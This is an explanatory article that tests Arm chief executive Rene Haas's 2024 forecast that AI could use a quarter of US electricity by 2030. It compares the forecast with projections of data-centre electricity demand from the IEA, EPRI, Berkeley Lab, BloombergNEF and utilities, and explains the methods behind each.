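# Rene Haas's 2024 forecast that AI could use a quarter of US electricity by 2030

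## What Haas said, and what a quarter of US electricity means

In April 2024 Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, said that AI data centres could take 20 to 25% of US power requirements by 2030, up from 4% or less at the time. A data centre is a building that houses servers and their storage, networking and cooling. Most of the work done in data centres is unrelated to AI, such as running websites, streamed films, online banks and office software. An AI data centre is a data centre, or part of one, built mainly to train or run AI models.

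Arm is a British company that designs processors and, in 2024, made its money by licensing the designs to other firms. Its designs are in 99% of smartphones, according to Fortune (2024), largely because they use so little energy. By 2024, Arm was also promoting that low energy use to data centre owners.

Haas made the remark to the Wall Street Journal while promoting a research programme that his company, Arm, was helping to fund. US and Japanese officials announced the programme shortly afterwards, on 9 April 2024, during a state visit by Japan's prime minister. It consisted of two AI research partnerships, one between the University of Washington and the University of Tsukuba, the other between Carnegie Mellon and Keio. The $110 million in funding came from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Arm with its parent company SoftBank, and nine Japanese companies, according to U.S. Embassy Tokyo's *The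 United States and Japan Announce Two New University-Corporate AI Partnerships* (2024). Arm and SoftBank pledged $25 million of it, and the work at Carnegie Mellon and Keio was to include ways of reducing AI's electricity use.

The wording here comes from a retelling of the Journal's story by the news service Benzinga, in IBKR Campus' *AI Could Consume 25% Of US Power By 2030* (2024). Haas called the appetite of AI models "insatiable" because "the more information they gather to get smarter, the more power it takes". He said AI data centres could use 20 to 25% of US electricity by 2030 if energy efficiency did not improve.

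It is hard to tell how strong Haas's condition was, because the retellings differ. Tom's Hardware's *AI may eventually consume a quarter of America's power by 2030* says "great improvements" in efficiency, or more regulation, would avert the outcome. Maruccia, in *AI data centers could soon become a scourge for the energy industry*, says "significant breakthroughs" would. Chips become more efficient with nearly every generation, so a world with no improvement after 2024 was never likely. If Haas was assuming no improvement, he was describing a hypothetical, but if he was assuming ordinary progress without a breakthrough, he was making something close to a real forecast.

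Within a week, Arm was repeating the claim without the lower end of the range. On 15 April its marketing chief, Ami Badani, told a conference in London that generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and video) could use a quarter of all US power in 2030. According to Fortune, she presented chips that use minimal energy, which Arm designs, as the remedy.

### Four per cent of what?

"Power requirements" is a loose phrase. Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, and for a large data centre it is conveniently measured in gigawatts (GW). Energy is the total used over time, and for a whole country it is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to one billion kilowatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh.

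A quarter of US peak power demand differs from a quarter of the electricity the US uses in a year. Data centres draw power at a fairly even rate day and night, while demand from homes and offices varies with the weather and time of day, so data centres have a larger share of annual energy use than of peak demand. The published figures near Haas's 4% are all shares of annual energy, so it makes sense to read the 20 to 25% the same way, as data centres' annual electricity use divided by total US electricity use in the same year.

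The 4% figure was about right for all data centres in 2024, but far too high for AI alone. EPRI, a research institute that works with the electricity industry, puts all data centres at 4 to 5% of US electricity and AI at 15 to 25% of data-centre use in *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), which makes AI between 0.6 and 1.25% of the national total. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives a higher estimate for AI. It uses 2025 data from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, and puts all US data centres at about 5% and the AI-focused ones at probably around 2%. Both estimates can be roughly right, because EPRI counts AI workloads wherever they run, from a base of 2024 figures, while Ritchie counts whole facilities a year later, after a lot more building.

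"4% or less" is technically true on either reading, since 1% is less than 4%. But reaching 25% would mean about a sixfold increase in share from 4%, or a twenty-five-fold increase from 1%. Maruccia's article confuses the two readings by describing the 4% as the consumption of "US-based AI companies".

Haas most likely started from the electricity used by all data centres and expected AI to account for the growth. Badani did the same in London, starting from the 2% of world electricity that she said data centres use and then discussing what generative AI might add. This reading is also more generous to Haas, because a smaller increase would be needed to reach a quarter of US electricity.

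### The missing calculation

Neither Haas nor Arm seems to have published a calculation behind the 20 to 25%. Journalists looked for one at the time, and Tom's Hardware suggested that Haas "may have been citing" an IEA report from that January. The suggestion is reasonable for his starting point, since IEA's *Electricity 2024* (2024) put US data centre use at around 200 TWh in 2022, or about 4% of US demand.

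The IEA, though, forecast that US data centres would use almost 260 TWh in 2026, or 6% of the country's electricity demand, and attributed the growth to 5G networks, cloud services and state tax incentives. Its passage on the US has no figure for 2030, but another four years of growth at the same pace would bring the share to 8 or 9%. Haas would have needed some further assumption about AI to reach 25%, and nobody outside Arm knows what it was.

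Tom's Hardware cited the IEA report's figures for energy per query, which were 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request and 0.3 for a Google search. S&P Global (2024) quotes the IEA's estimate that handling 9 billion searches a day this way would add almost 10 TWh of demand a year. That is about a quarter of one per cent of US electricity. Even at 2.9 watt-hours each, using 1,000 TWh in a year would take some 950 billion requests a day, roughly a hundred times the number of searches the IEA assumed.

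The 2.9 watt-hour figure is also out of date. Ritchie finds that newer estimates for a typical text query cluster around 0.3 watt-hours, including 0.24 from Google for its Gemini model and 0.34 from OpenAI's chief executive. Agents, meaning AI tools that plan and carry out a task over several steps, use several to tens of watt-hours per task. In a rough IEA calculation she cites, 10 billion chatbot questions a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used worldwide in 2025. The companies don't publish a breakdown of the other 98%, but some of it goes to training, video generation and the AI inside search results, advertising and social media. Energy per chat question is a poor guide to AI's total consumption, which kept climbing while the estimate per question fell about tenfold.

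Haas gives a forecast with a source in one document, a post on Arm's website titled *Arm's Mission to Help Tackle AI's Insatiable Energy Needs*. He cites the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, as saying that US data centres used 2.5% of the country's electricity in 2022, or about 130 TWh, and would use 7.5%, or about 390 TWh, by 2030. The post seems to date from around 17 April 2024, about a week after the Journal's story, since Bloomberg published an interview that day in which Haas makes much the same case. The post does not include the 20 to 25% figure.

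Within about a week, Haas endorsed two figures for 2030, one about three times the other. The lower one covers all data centres. The consultancy expected 260 TWh of growth and attributed only about 70 TWh of it to generative AI, according to SSTI's *Data centers projected to strain electric grid*.

(The consultancy's percentages need some care. If 390 TWh is 7.5%, total US use in 2030 is 5,200 TWh, which is high but possible. If 130 TWh is 2.5%, total use in 2022 was also 5,200 TWh, and it wasn't: Tom's Hardware quotes official figures that put consumption that year at about 3,900 TWh. The share in 2022 should have been a little over 3%.)

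Arm had an obvious commercial interest in these warnings, because a company that sells efficiency benefits when people worry about electricity. Bloomberg's *AI Computing Is on Pace to Consume More Energy Than India* (2024) notes that Haas stood to gain if the industry moved to Arm's designs, and gives his estimate that such custom chips could cut data-centre power by more than 15%. The trade publication Fierce Electronics called the blog post "basically an advertisement for Neoverse", Arm's line of data-centre processors, but granted that developers in Virginia, Georgia, Texas and elsewhere were struggling to get power. Arm's interest is a good reason to want a calculation, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong. In his favour, Haas used the lower figure and named its source in the blog post, where he was most openly selling Arm's products.

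Haas has continued to raise concerns about AI's power use. According to Arm (2026), he argued at Davos in January 2026 that running AI only in the cloud is unsustainable in the long term. Later that year Arm began selling its own data-centre processor, with Meta as the first customer, which increased its stake in the argument. Haas told Thompson, in *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips*, that power efficiency had once been "a nice to have" in data centres but was now existential. He also doubted that gas turbine makers would expand fast enough to serve another 5 to 10 GW. The 20 to 25% forecast appears in neither that interview nor Arm's account of Davos.

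### From a share to terawatt-hours

In their *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Total use was therefore about 4,080 TWh, of which everything other than data centres (the "other load") used about 3,890 TWh.

The tempting next step is to take a quarter of 4,080 and get 1,020 TWh. This is too low, because the data centres' own growth makes the total bigger. If they used 1,020 TWh and the other load stayed where it was, the country would use 4,910 TWh, and their share would be 21%. To do it properly, write D for the data centres' use, L for the other load and s for the share. Then s = D / (D + L), which rearranges to:

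D = L × s / (1 − s)

To reach a 20% share of US electricity use, data centres would have to use a quarter as much as everyone else put together, and to reach 25%, a third as much.

The answer also depends on how much electricity is used for everything else. Electric cars, heat pumps and new factories all add to this other load, and the more it grows, the more electricity data centres must use to reach a given share. Smith and colleagues calculate that forecasts by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, imply that the other load will grow by 926 TWh, or 24%, between 2024 and 2030. The table shows the result with and without that growth, and the average power each amount represents.

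| Other load in 2030 | Data-centre use for a 20% share | Data-centre use for a 25% share |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, at about 3,890 TWh | 970 TWh (111 GW) | 1,300 TWh (148 GW) |
| Up 24%, to about 4,820 TWh | 1,200 TWh (137 GW) | 1,600 TWh (183 GW) |

Data centres drew an average of 22 GW in 2024. Their use would have to grow to between five and more than eight times that level in six years, or by 31 to 42% a year. The 390 TWh in Haas's blog post is between a quarter and two fifths of the amounts in the table.

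The figures above use the generous reading, which counts every data centre. If AI alone must reach 20 to 25%, while conventional data centres stay at about 150 TWh and all other load stays flat, AI would need about 1,010 to 1,350 TWh. By EPRI's proportions, it used roughly 29 to 48 TWh in 2024, so it would have to grow at least twentyfold. Data centres of all kinds would then use 23 to 28% of US electricity.

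One way to reconcile Haas's two figures is to treat the higher as the outcome without efficiency gains and the lower as the outcome with them. With other load up 24%, the gains would have to cut data-centre use by two thirds to three quarters. Arm's chips would not be enough alone, because a 15% saving would reduce a 25% share only to about 22%. Steady improvement in AI hardware and software might be enough, since a three- or fourfold efficiency gain over six years is not outlandish in this industry. On this reading, though, the 20 to 25% was never an estimate of what would happen, and Haas should be judged against a figure nearer 7.5%.

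Haas's own blog post complicates this reconciliation. "Every watt saved enables more compute", he writes, and he suggests using the savings to add AI capacity within the same supply of power. Better efficiency would then allow more AI but leave electricity use about the same. Evidence since then tends to support him. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the power each AI task consumes is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy, yet data centres worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

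## How the IEA, EPRI and Berkeley Lab reach their figures for 2030

The best-known forecasts for 2030 come from three research bodies. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) and the IEA count servers, while EPRI counts the data centres that developers are building or planning. All three expect data centres to use less than 20% of US electricity by 2030.

### Counting servers

Smith and colleagues, who published Berkeley Lab's latest forecast in June 2026, start from sales. They buy data on shipments of servers and accelerators (chips specialised for AI work) from market research firms, mainly the International Data Corporation (IDC). To get from sales to electricity, they first work out how many servers are switched on in a given year: last year's number, plus new shipments, minus the machines that have reached the end of their working life. They then estimate the average power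 that each type of server draws:

average power = working power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the work a server does over the year as a share of the most it could do. Multiplying the number of servers by their average power and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives their annual energy use. Adding the energy used by storage and networking equipment gives the total for all the computing equipment. Multiplying that total by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity used by the whole building divided by the electricity used by the computing equipment, gives the energy use of the whole building. The building uses more than the equipment mainly because of cooling.

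Readers can follow Smith and colleagues' main forecast, the reference case, through these steps using the percentages they publish. In that forecast, the US has nearly 19 million AI servers in 2030, drawing a little over 2 kilowatts each on average, which comes to about 357 TWh. Conventional servers add about 68 TWh, and storage and networking about 52 TWh. Multiplying the sum, 477 TWh, by a PUE of 1.36 gives a total of 649 TWh.

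This is 11.8% of the electricity that NERC, the grid reliability body, expects the US to use in 2030. Read literally, Haas's claim covers only AI. AI servers and their proportional share of the cooling would use about 485 TWh, or 9% of the US total.

Customers place orders only six months to two years ahead, so IDC's shipment forecasts are least certain beyond that. For later years, Smith and colleagues treat every high-end graphics chip as the equivalent of Nvidia's B300, reasoning that the supply of silicon limits production and that a chip's power use rises with the amount of silicon in it. Between editions of its data, IDC cut its forecast of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised its revenue forecast, because it now expects fewer and more powerful chips.

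Smith and colleagues therefore vary the doubtful inputs one at a time. If accelerator shipments are 15% lower, data centres use 578 TWh in 2030, 11% less than in the reference case. IDC may overstate US shipments, partly because it uses its worldwide figure for custom AI chips as its US figure, although Google, for example, also runs its own chips in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Raising shipments of custom chips by 15%, which brings them closer to a rival firm's count, adds only 2% to electricity use. If accelerators last four years instead of five, fewer are running at any one time, and the total falls by 9% to 590 TWh.

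The biggest uncertainty is how heavily AI servers will be used and how much power they will draw when idle. Most will answer users' requests, and operators need enough servers for the busiest hours, so many will be little used the rest of the time. In the reference case, these servers work at 20% of their capacity in 2030 and draw 20% of their rated (maximum) power when idle. Raising both figures to 30% increases the total by 21%, to 782 TWh. The effect is so large because, if a busy server draws its full rated power, its average draw rises from 36% of that power to 51%.

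The evidence on idle power is limited. The 20% figure comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a hardware architect at a large chip maker confirmed it. But other industry experts told the Berkeley Lab team that idle power could reach 50% in commercial AI data centres, where operators keep servers ready to answer users quickly. A rough calculation using 50%, with the reference case otherwise unchanged, gives around 900 TWh. Berkeley Lab's estimate would then be seriously low, but 900 TWh is still below the 970 TWh at the bottom of Haas's range.

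Setting every input to its lowest or highest value gives outer bounds of 521 and 843 TWh, or 9.5 to 15.3% of US electricity. Smith and colleagues call this a stress test and think it unlikely that every input will be wrong in the same direction.

In December 2024, Berkeley Lab forecast that data centres would use 6.7 to 12% of US electricity in 2028. The new reference case puts their use at 464 TWh in 2028, which is in the middle of the old range. The higher figure for 2030 mostly reflects two more years of growth rather than a change in outlook.

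### Counting projects

EPRI starts from buildings. Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Intelligence 2026*, add up the data-centre capacity in each state that is operating, under construction or announced. They then assume how much of the unfinished capacity will be running by 2030. EPRI gives three cases:

| Case | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
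|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The low case comes to about 380 TWh and the high case to about 790 TWh. By the same proportions, the medium case would be around 580 TWh, not far from Berkeley Lab's reference case. The agreement is mildly reassuring because counting servers can miss a shortage of powered buildings to put them in, while counting buildings can miss a shortage of chips.

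The completion rates are judgements, and they account for the entire twofold difference between the low and high cases. *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) quotes Wilson as saying there is "a lot of uncertainty" about how much developers will finish.

The step from capacity to energy matters too. A new data centre takes several years to fill with servers, and even then it rarely draws its stated maximum. Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, in *Powering Intelligence*, put US computing capacity at 35 to 44 GW in 2024 and 56 to 132 GW in 2030. Comparing these figures with the energy totals suggests that average draw, including cooling, was about half to three fifths of capacity in 2024 but will be around 70 to 75% in 2030. EPRI seems to expect new data centres to run considerably harder than existing ones. That is plausible for sites that train AI models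 around the clock, but less so for sites that answer users' requests, if Berkeley Lab is right about how little those servers do. At the 2024 ratio, the high case would come to between 580 and 690 TWh instead of 790. (EPRI's totals also include cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab leaves out.)

EPRI's forecast has risen so much since 2024 that the top of its old range for 2030 is close to the bottom of the new one. *Powering Intelligence* (2024), published a month after Haas's remark, used a much simpler method. It took an estimate of 152 TWh for 2023 and applied four growth rates. The lowest, 3.7% a year, was based on a market forecast made before ChatGPT came out, and the highest, 15% a year, was for rapid adoption of AI with limited efficiency gains. The results for 2030 ranged from 196 to 404 TWh, or 4.6 to 9.1% of US electricity.

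EPRI says the new range is about 60% higher than its 2024 estimates, mainly because of a surge in projects announced or under construction. But both ends of the range are nearly double the May 2024 figures, so the 60% may refer to a different baseline. Part of the increase must also come from the change of method, since the earlier forecast didn't count projects.

Some states are already well above the national average. Data centres use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity today, and in the medium case they use over 20% in eight states by 2030. Haas's figure of a quarter is ordinary for a state with many data centres but hard to reach for the country as a whole.

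### Why the IEA's forecast is lower

IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of an April 2025 report, projects that US data centres will use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, bringing their total to roughly 425 TWh. IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) leaves the projection almost unchanged, at 426 TWh for the US and about 950 TWh for the world.

The IEA kept its forecast despite a boom in investment because it thinks shortages make faster growth before 2030 less likely. The clearest example is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Analysts estimate that through the end of 2027, the world's factories can make enough of it for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year. The IEA had already assumed roughly that pace of building. It thinks growth is more likely to exceed its forecast after 2030, once manufacturers have had time to expand.

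The IEA took its method from Berkeley Lab, but its figure is 426 TWh and Berkeley Lab's is 649 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments. Their IDC data run to late 2025, while the IEA's main shipment series dates from 2024, although the IEA checks it against newer data from other firms. The IEA also divides world shipments among regions, whereas Berkeley Lab assigns all custom AI chips to the United States.

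Cooling also accounts for some of the gap. The IEA expects an average PUE of 1.23 in the US in 2030, compared with Berkeley Lab's 1.36. With the IEA's ratio, Berkeley Lab's total would drop to about 590 TWh, closing more than a quarter of the gap.

The lower ratio looks more likely, even on Berkeley Lab's own evidence. Smith and colleagues estimate a PUE of only 1.136 for facilities serving AI equipment in 2030, and AI servers make up three quarters of the computing load in their reference case. For the overall average to be 1.36, all other data centres would need a PUE of about 2, much worse than the 2018 national average of 1.55. Unless the 1.136 applies to only some AI servers, the reference case is probably about 10% too high.

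Haas's forecast of 20 to 25% means 970 to 1,600 TWh for the US alone. The IEA expects data centres in all countries together to use about 950 TWh in 2030, slightly more than it says Japan uses today for all purposes. Even in the IEA's fastest-growing case, Lift-Off, the world total is 1,008 TWh.

### Comparing the forecasts with 20 to 25%

Some private forecasters expect more than the IEA does. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, forecast in 2024 that data centres would use nearly 15% of US electricity by 2030. According to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026), the energy research company BloombergNEF expects them to use about 12% in 2030 and 20% in 2035, five years later than Haas forecast.

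BloombergNEF has raised its forecast of data-centre demand quickly. In December 2025 it expected 106 GW in 2035, 36% more than it had forecast in April, according to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025). In July 2026, BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) raised the 2035 figure to 194 GW and put the 2030 figure at 118 GW, 52% above the previous forecast. The main reason was another 101 GW of announced projects.

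Forecasts based on projects have therefore jumped, while those based on servers have hardly changed. Berkeley Lab's figure for 2028 is still in the middle of its old range, and the IEA's figure for 2030 is the same as it was a year earlier. Developers can announce a data centre much faster than anyone can build a chip factory, so the forecasts based on servers are probably the better guide to 2030.

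The table compares the forecasts. To put them on a common basis, its last column recalculates each share with electricity demand outside data centres held at its 2024 level.

| Forecast | Method | US data-centre use in 2030 | Published share | Share if other load stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haas, April 2024 | None published | 970–1,300 TWh if other load stays flat | 20–25% | 20–25% |
| SemiAnalysis, 2024 | Private forecast | – | Nearly 15% | – |
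| EPRI, May 2024 | Assumed growth rates | 196–404 TWh | 4.6–9.1% | 4.8–9.4% |
| Berkeley Lab, December 2024 | Server shipments | – | 6.7–12% (in 2028) | – |
| IEA, April 2025 | Server shipments | About 425 TWh | – | 9.9% |
| EPRI, February 2026 | Project pipeline | 380–790 TWh | 9–17% | 8.9–16.9% |
| IEA, April 2026 | Server shipments | 426 TWh | – | 9.9% |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | Server shipments | 649 TWh (521–843) | 11.8% (9.5–15.3%) | 14.3% (11.8–17.8%) |
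| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | Project pipeline | – (118 GW of capacity) | About 12% (20% in 2035) | – |

The share depends heavily on which total is used. Berkeley Lab's upper bound of 843 TWh is 15.3% of the roughly 5,500 TWh that NERC expects the US to use in 2030. It is about 21% of all the electricity the US used in 2024, which is within Haas's range. But the 2024 total leaves out the data centres' own growth since then. Including that growth lowers the share to 17.8%, even if all other use stays flat. For 843 TWh to be 20% of the total, other use would have to fall by 13%.

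NERC's total may well be too high. To reach it, US electricity use would have to grow by about 5% a year from 2024 to 2030. EPRI expects 2 to 3.6% a year, depending on the case, and growth between 2019 and 2024 averaged only 0.8%. The IEA also seems to expect much less growth in demand outside data centres than NERC does. In the IEA's forecast, data centres account for almost half of the growth in US demand. In Berkeley Lab's reference case they account for only a third, even though they add nearly twice as many terawatt-hours.

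Smith and colleagues also have to assume that NERC counts data centres the same way they do. If NERC has included more of them, some of the apparent growth in the other load is really from data centres. Either way, Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh could be nearer 14% of US electricity than 12%.

Forecasts in gigawatts are even easier to misread. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh is an average draw of 74 GW, but Smith and colleagues calculate that data centres would need 148 GW of grid connections to use that much, because they typically use only about half of the capacity they reserve. A reader who mistook the 148 GW for consumption would get about 1,300 TWh a year, which is a quarter of US electricity if other demand stays flat. Data centres would have to use 94% of BloombergNEF's 118 GW all year to reach even 970 TWh.

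Connecting data centres to the grid is also a challenge. Berkeley Lab's reference case implies connecting 17.4 GW of capacity a year until 2030, and the most data-centre capacity ever connected to the US grid in one year is 7.1 GW, according to Tom's Hardware. Power plants at the data centres could make up some of the difference.

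## Utility forecasts and the criticism of high projections

Electric utilities' forecasts come closest to Haas's range. The *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), by the power-sector consultancy Grid Strategies, adds up the forecasts that utilities file with the federal energy regulator. The utilities expect US peak demand to rise by 166 GW between 2025 and 2030, with data centres responsible for roughly 90 GW. The forecast five-year increase was 64 GW a year earlier and 24 GW in 2022.

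If data centres added 90 GW of demand and drew all of it every hour of the year, they would use about 790 TWh more than the 192 TWh they used in 2024. The total of 980 TWh would be 20% of US electricity if other demand stayed flat. If the utilities' forecasts are right, data centres could therefore reach the bottom of Haas's range.

There are good reasons not to believe the utilities' forecasts. Levy (2025) reported for the Associated Press that lawmakers and regulators were asking whether they could trust them. Grid Strategies itself estimates that utilities may overstate data-centre growth by 25 GW, according to *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* by RMI, an energy research non-profit. Subtracting 25 GW lowers the share to about 16%.

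### How a utility turns requests into a forecast

A developer who wants to build a data centre sends the local utility a connection request, stating how much power the site will need and when. The utility adds up the requests, drops or discounts the ones it doubts, and spreads the remaining demand over the years the buildings will take to fill. It then adds this to its forecast for homes, shops and factories. Utilities care most about peak demand, because they need enough power plants and lines for the busiest hour. Some forecasters also estimate annual use, and the California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026) describes a method for estimating both from the same requests.

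PJM runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. It has no queue of its own for large customers, so it relies on utilities to report them (PJM, 2026). It asks for the utilities' figures each July, reviews them in the autumn and publishes a forecast in January. According to RMI, projects due within three years must show a firm commitment, such as a service agreement or a construction commitment. PJM discounts later projects unless the developer has passed milestones such as securing a site.

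PJM then adjusts the size of each project, assuming that a data centre will use 70% of its final capacity unless the utility can justify another figure, according to a February presentation by PJM (2026). PJM also compares the total with national projections. For 2030, utilities submitted roughly 60 GW of large loads and PJM accepted 34 GW, according to Modo Energy, an energy analytics firm.

### Why developers request more power than they use

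Developers often approach several utilities about one data centre to compare prices and incentives before they choose a site. Each utility may then count the project in its forecast. Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, note that only national or regional tracking would catch the duplicates, and that nobody publishes such data. The consultancy London Economics International (2025) blames the developers' business model for over-forecasting and finds an "inherent bias" in the resulting outlooks.

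Many other projects run late or never open. RMI cites a May 2026 JP Morgan analysis that found more than 60% of the capacity planned for completion in 2027 was not yet under construction. It also cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the projects due by 2026 might not open by the end of the year.

Even a finished data centre draws less power than its developer requested, because it fills slowly and its operator reserves spare capacity for backup and maintenance. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use about 50% of their connection capacity on average, but caution that the evidence is thin and that the industry is trying to increase this share.

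ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, compared past requests for large loads with what happened. Those due between 2022 and 2024 opened about 220 days late on average, and data centres reached about half the load they had requested. ERCOT's adjusted forecast now assumes a 180-day delay for contracted projects and counts half of the requested load. As a result, its forecast for 2030 includes 37% of the total requested.

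ERCOT's half is the load a site reaches as a share of its request, while Berkeley Lab's half is average draw as a share of connection capacity. Both figures include the spare capacity, so multiplying them to conclude that data centres use a quarter of what they request would count it twice.

PJM has also started to check its forecasts. Its *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026) compares earlier large-load forecasts with operating data, and PJM plans to repeat the comparison every May. Boyd (2026) warns in *Load Adjustment Accuracy Report* that the data may include customers other than data centres.

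### What happened when AEP Ohio charged for a place in the queue

Data centre developers had requested 30 GW from AEP Ohio, a utility whose peak demand is typically 10.5 GW. In 2025 the state regulator approved new terms that required developers to cover non-refundable study fees, accept exit fees if they broke their contracts, and show that they could pay. Under those terms they signed contracts for 5.6 GW, according to RMI.

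Converting these amounts to annual energy shows how far a queue can mislead:

- 30 GW × 8,760 hours = 263 TWh
- 30 GW × 50% × 8,760 hours = 131 TWh
- 5.6 GW × 50% × 8,760 hours = 25 TWh

The first figure is more than all US data centres used in 2024, and more than ten times the likely use under the new contracts. AEP Ohio still has plenty of growth ahead, because developers had contracted for another 12.2 GW before the new terms. Some of the projects that dropped out may have moved to utilities with easier terms, where they would still add to national demand.

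The table gives recent figures for four areas. They cover different years and stages, so adding them together would be meaningless.

| Grid operator or utility | Amount requested | Amount after screening | What the lower figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | About 60 GW for 2030 | 34 GW | Large loads that PJM accepted, mostly data centres |
| ERCOT | – | 37% of requests for 2030 | Large loads after allowances for delay and unused capacity |
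| Georgia Power | Over 68 GW for 2032 | Roughly 8 GW | Projects past the early "technical review" stage |
| AEP Ohio | 30 GW before the new terms | 5.6 GW | Contracts signed under the new terms |

Georgia Power's 68 GW is about four times its record peak demand. If every project went ahead, the utility would have to connect more than 11 GW of large loads a year, compared with about 0.1 GW a year before 2021.

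Stricter screening has lowered PJM's near-term forecast but not its long-term one. PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026) credits the new discounts with reducing the large loads forecast for the next few years. According to Power Magazine, forecast peak demand for summer 2028 fell by 4.4 GW, or 2.6%. Yet PJM raised its ten-year forecast of peak demand growth from 3.1% to 3.6% a year, according to Utility Dive.

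PJM's utilities have since lowered their large-load forecasts again. PJM had planned a backstop purchase of 6.8 GW of power supply to cover data-centre growth, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think it could be as little as 0.63 GW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

### Criticism of the 25% figure

No researcher seems to have published a criticism that mentions Haas or his 25% figure. News outlets such as Tom's Hardware reported the figure without analyzing it further. Critics argue against high forecasts in general, so each argument needs to be tested against both Haas's 25% and the roughly 12% that Berkeley Lab and BloombergNEF expect.

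Haas's forecast was an outlier even in 2024. Late that year, Liebreich's BloombergNEF article *Generative AI* collected the main forecasts for data centres' share of US electricity in 2030. Goldman Sachs expected 8%, the consultancy McKinsey expected up to 12%, and SemiAnalysis had the highest forecast, at nearly 15%.

Jonathan Koomey, a leading sceptic of high projections, has studied the electricity use of computers for decades, first at Berkeley Lab. Announcing his 2025 guide, Koomey (2025) wrote that data centres would "account for at most 25% of electricity demand by 2030", which could be mistaken for support for Haas's forecast. In the guide, the figure is 25% of the *growth* in demand between 2020 and 2030. The same calculation puts data centres' share of total use at about 8%.

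That calculation used the top of EPRI's 2024 range and assumed that electric cars, heating and industry would grow quickly. Replacing the EPRI figure with the top of its 2026 range, 790 TWh, raises data centres' share of growth to about two fifths and their share of total use to about 15%. Koomey's "at most" now looks too low, but the new result is still far below a quarter of all electricity.

### Is the boom only local?

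Koomey and Amory Lovins, a longtime advocate of energy efficiency and co-founder of RMI, argue that people mistake a few local booms for a national one. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) says many forecasts extrapolate from places such as northern Virginia. In *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, Koomey (2026) compares four Ohio utilities and finds significant recent growth only at AEP Ohio.

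Data-centre growth is concentrated in certain regions, as critics of high projections point out, but growth in one region can still be large enough to matter nationally. PJM expects data-centre demand in its area to grow by up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030. A constant 30 GW load would use 263 TWh a year. Even if no other region added any data centres, that growth would lift data centres' share of US electricity use to about 10%.

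Reaching 25% would require about three more regions to grow as much as PJM, but ERCOT is the only other region Koomey names as growing especially fast. The concentration of growth in a few regions is therefore a strong objection to 25% but a weak one to 12%.

The complaint about extrapolation doesn't apply to Berkeley Lab, because it counts chips for the whole country. Duplicate applications don't affect its count either, since a chip can only be in one building. Duplicates are more of a problem for BloombergNEF and EPRI. Both have raised their forecasts since Koomey and Lovins published their criticisms in 2025, but mainly because developers announced more projects, and the critics distrust such announcements.

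### Who gains from a high forecast?

Koomey, in *If you think new electricity load growth is a crisis, think again*, accuses utilities of using incomplete data to promote a sense of crisis out of self-interest. Regulators generally let utilities earn a return on what they build, so a forecast of high demand helps justify profitable construction. Lovins adds that 36 states subsidise data centres, which draws projects to particular places and makes demand there look unstoppable.

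The best evidence for this objection comes from large power customers. Data centres accounted for 80% of the growth in Georgia's projected power sales to 2028, but Lovins notes that five technology companies challenged the projection in 2024. They thought it was too high, even though they wanted plentiful power.

The critics also have interests at stake. Nvidia, which gains if people worry less about the electricity its chips use, paid for the 2025 guide. Koomey also discloses funding from Amazon, Microsoft and AMD for other work. These interests don't make the critics' arithmetic wrong, and the same is true of the utilities. Berkeley Lab sells neither chips nor electricity, so questioning motives does little to undermine its 12% figure.

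### Efficiency

Lovins's boldest claim is that AI's energy efficiency roughly quadruples every year. He relies partly on a 1999 estimate by the computer scientist Bill Joy and partly on Nvidia's own claims, including a 45,000-fold improvement since 2016 in running AI models, or nearly fourfold a year over eight years.

If he is right, the electricity needed for a given piece of AI work would fall by a factor of about 4,000 between 2024 and 2030. AI would then use almost no electricity in 2030 unless demand for it grew thousands of times over. So far, demand has more than kept up with efficiency. The energy used per chatbot question has fallen, but agents, video and other tasks that use more energy have spread. Koomey and colleagues concede that AI developers put all their efficiency gains into better models, but they expect companies to be more careful once AI has to cover its costs.

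They also reject the popular reply that efficiency always increases total consumption, known as the Jevons paradox. They argue that energy is only one of the costs of computing, so lowering the energy cost of each task need not lead to enough new tasks to cancel the saving. This seems right in general, but it leaves open what will happen with AI, where demand for more computing has been unusually strong.

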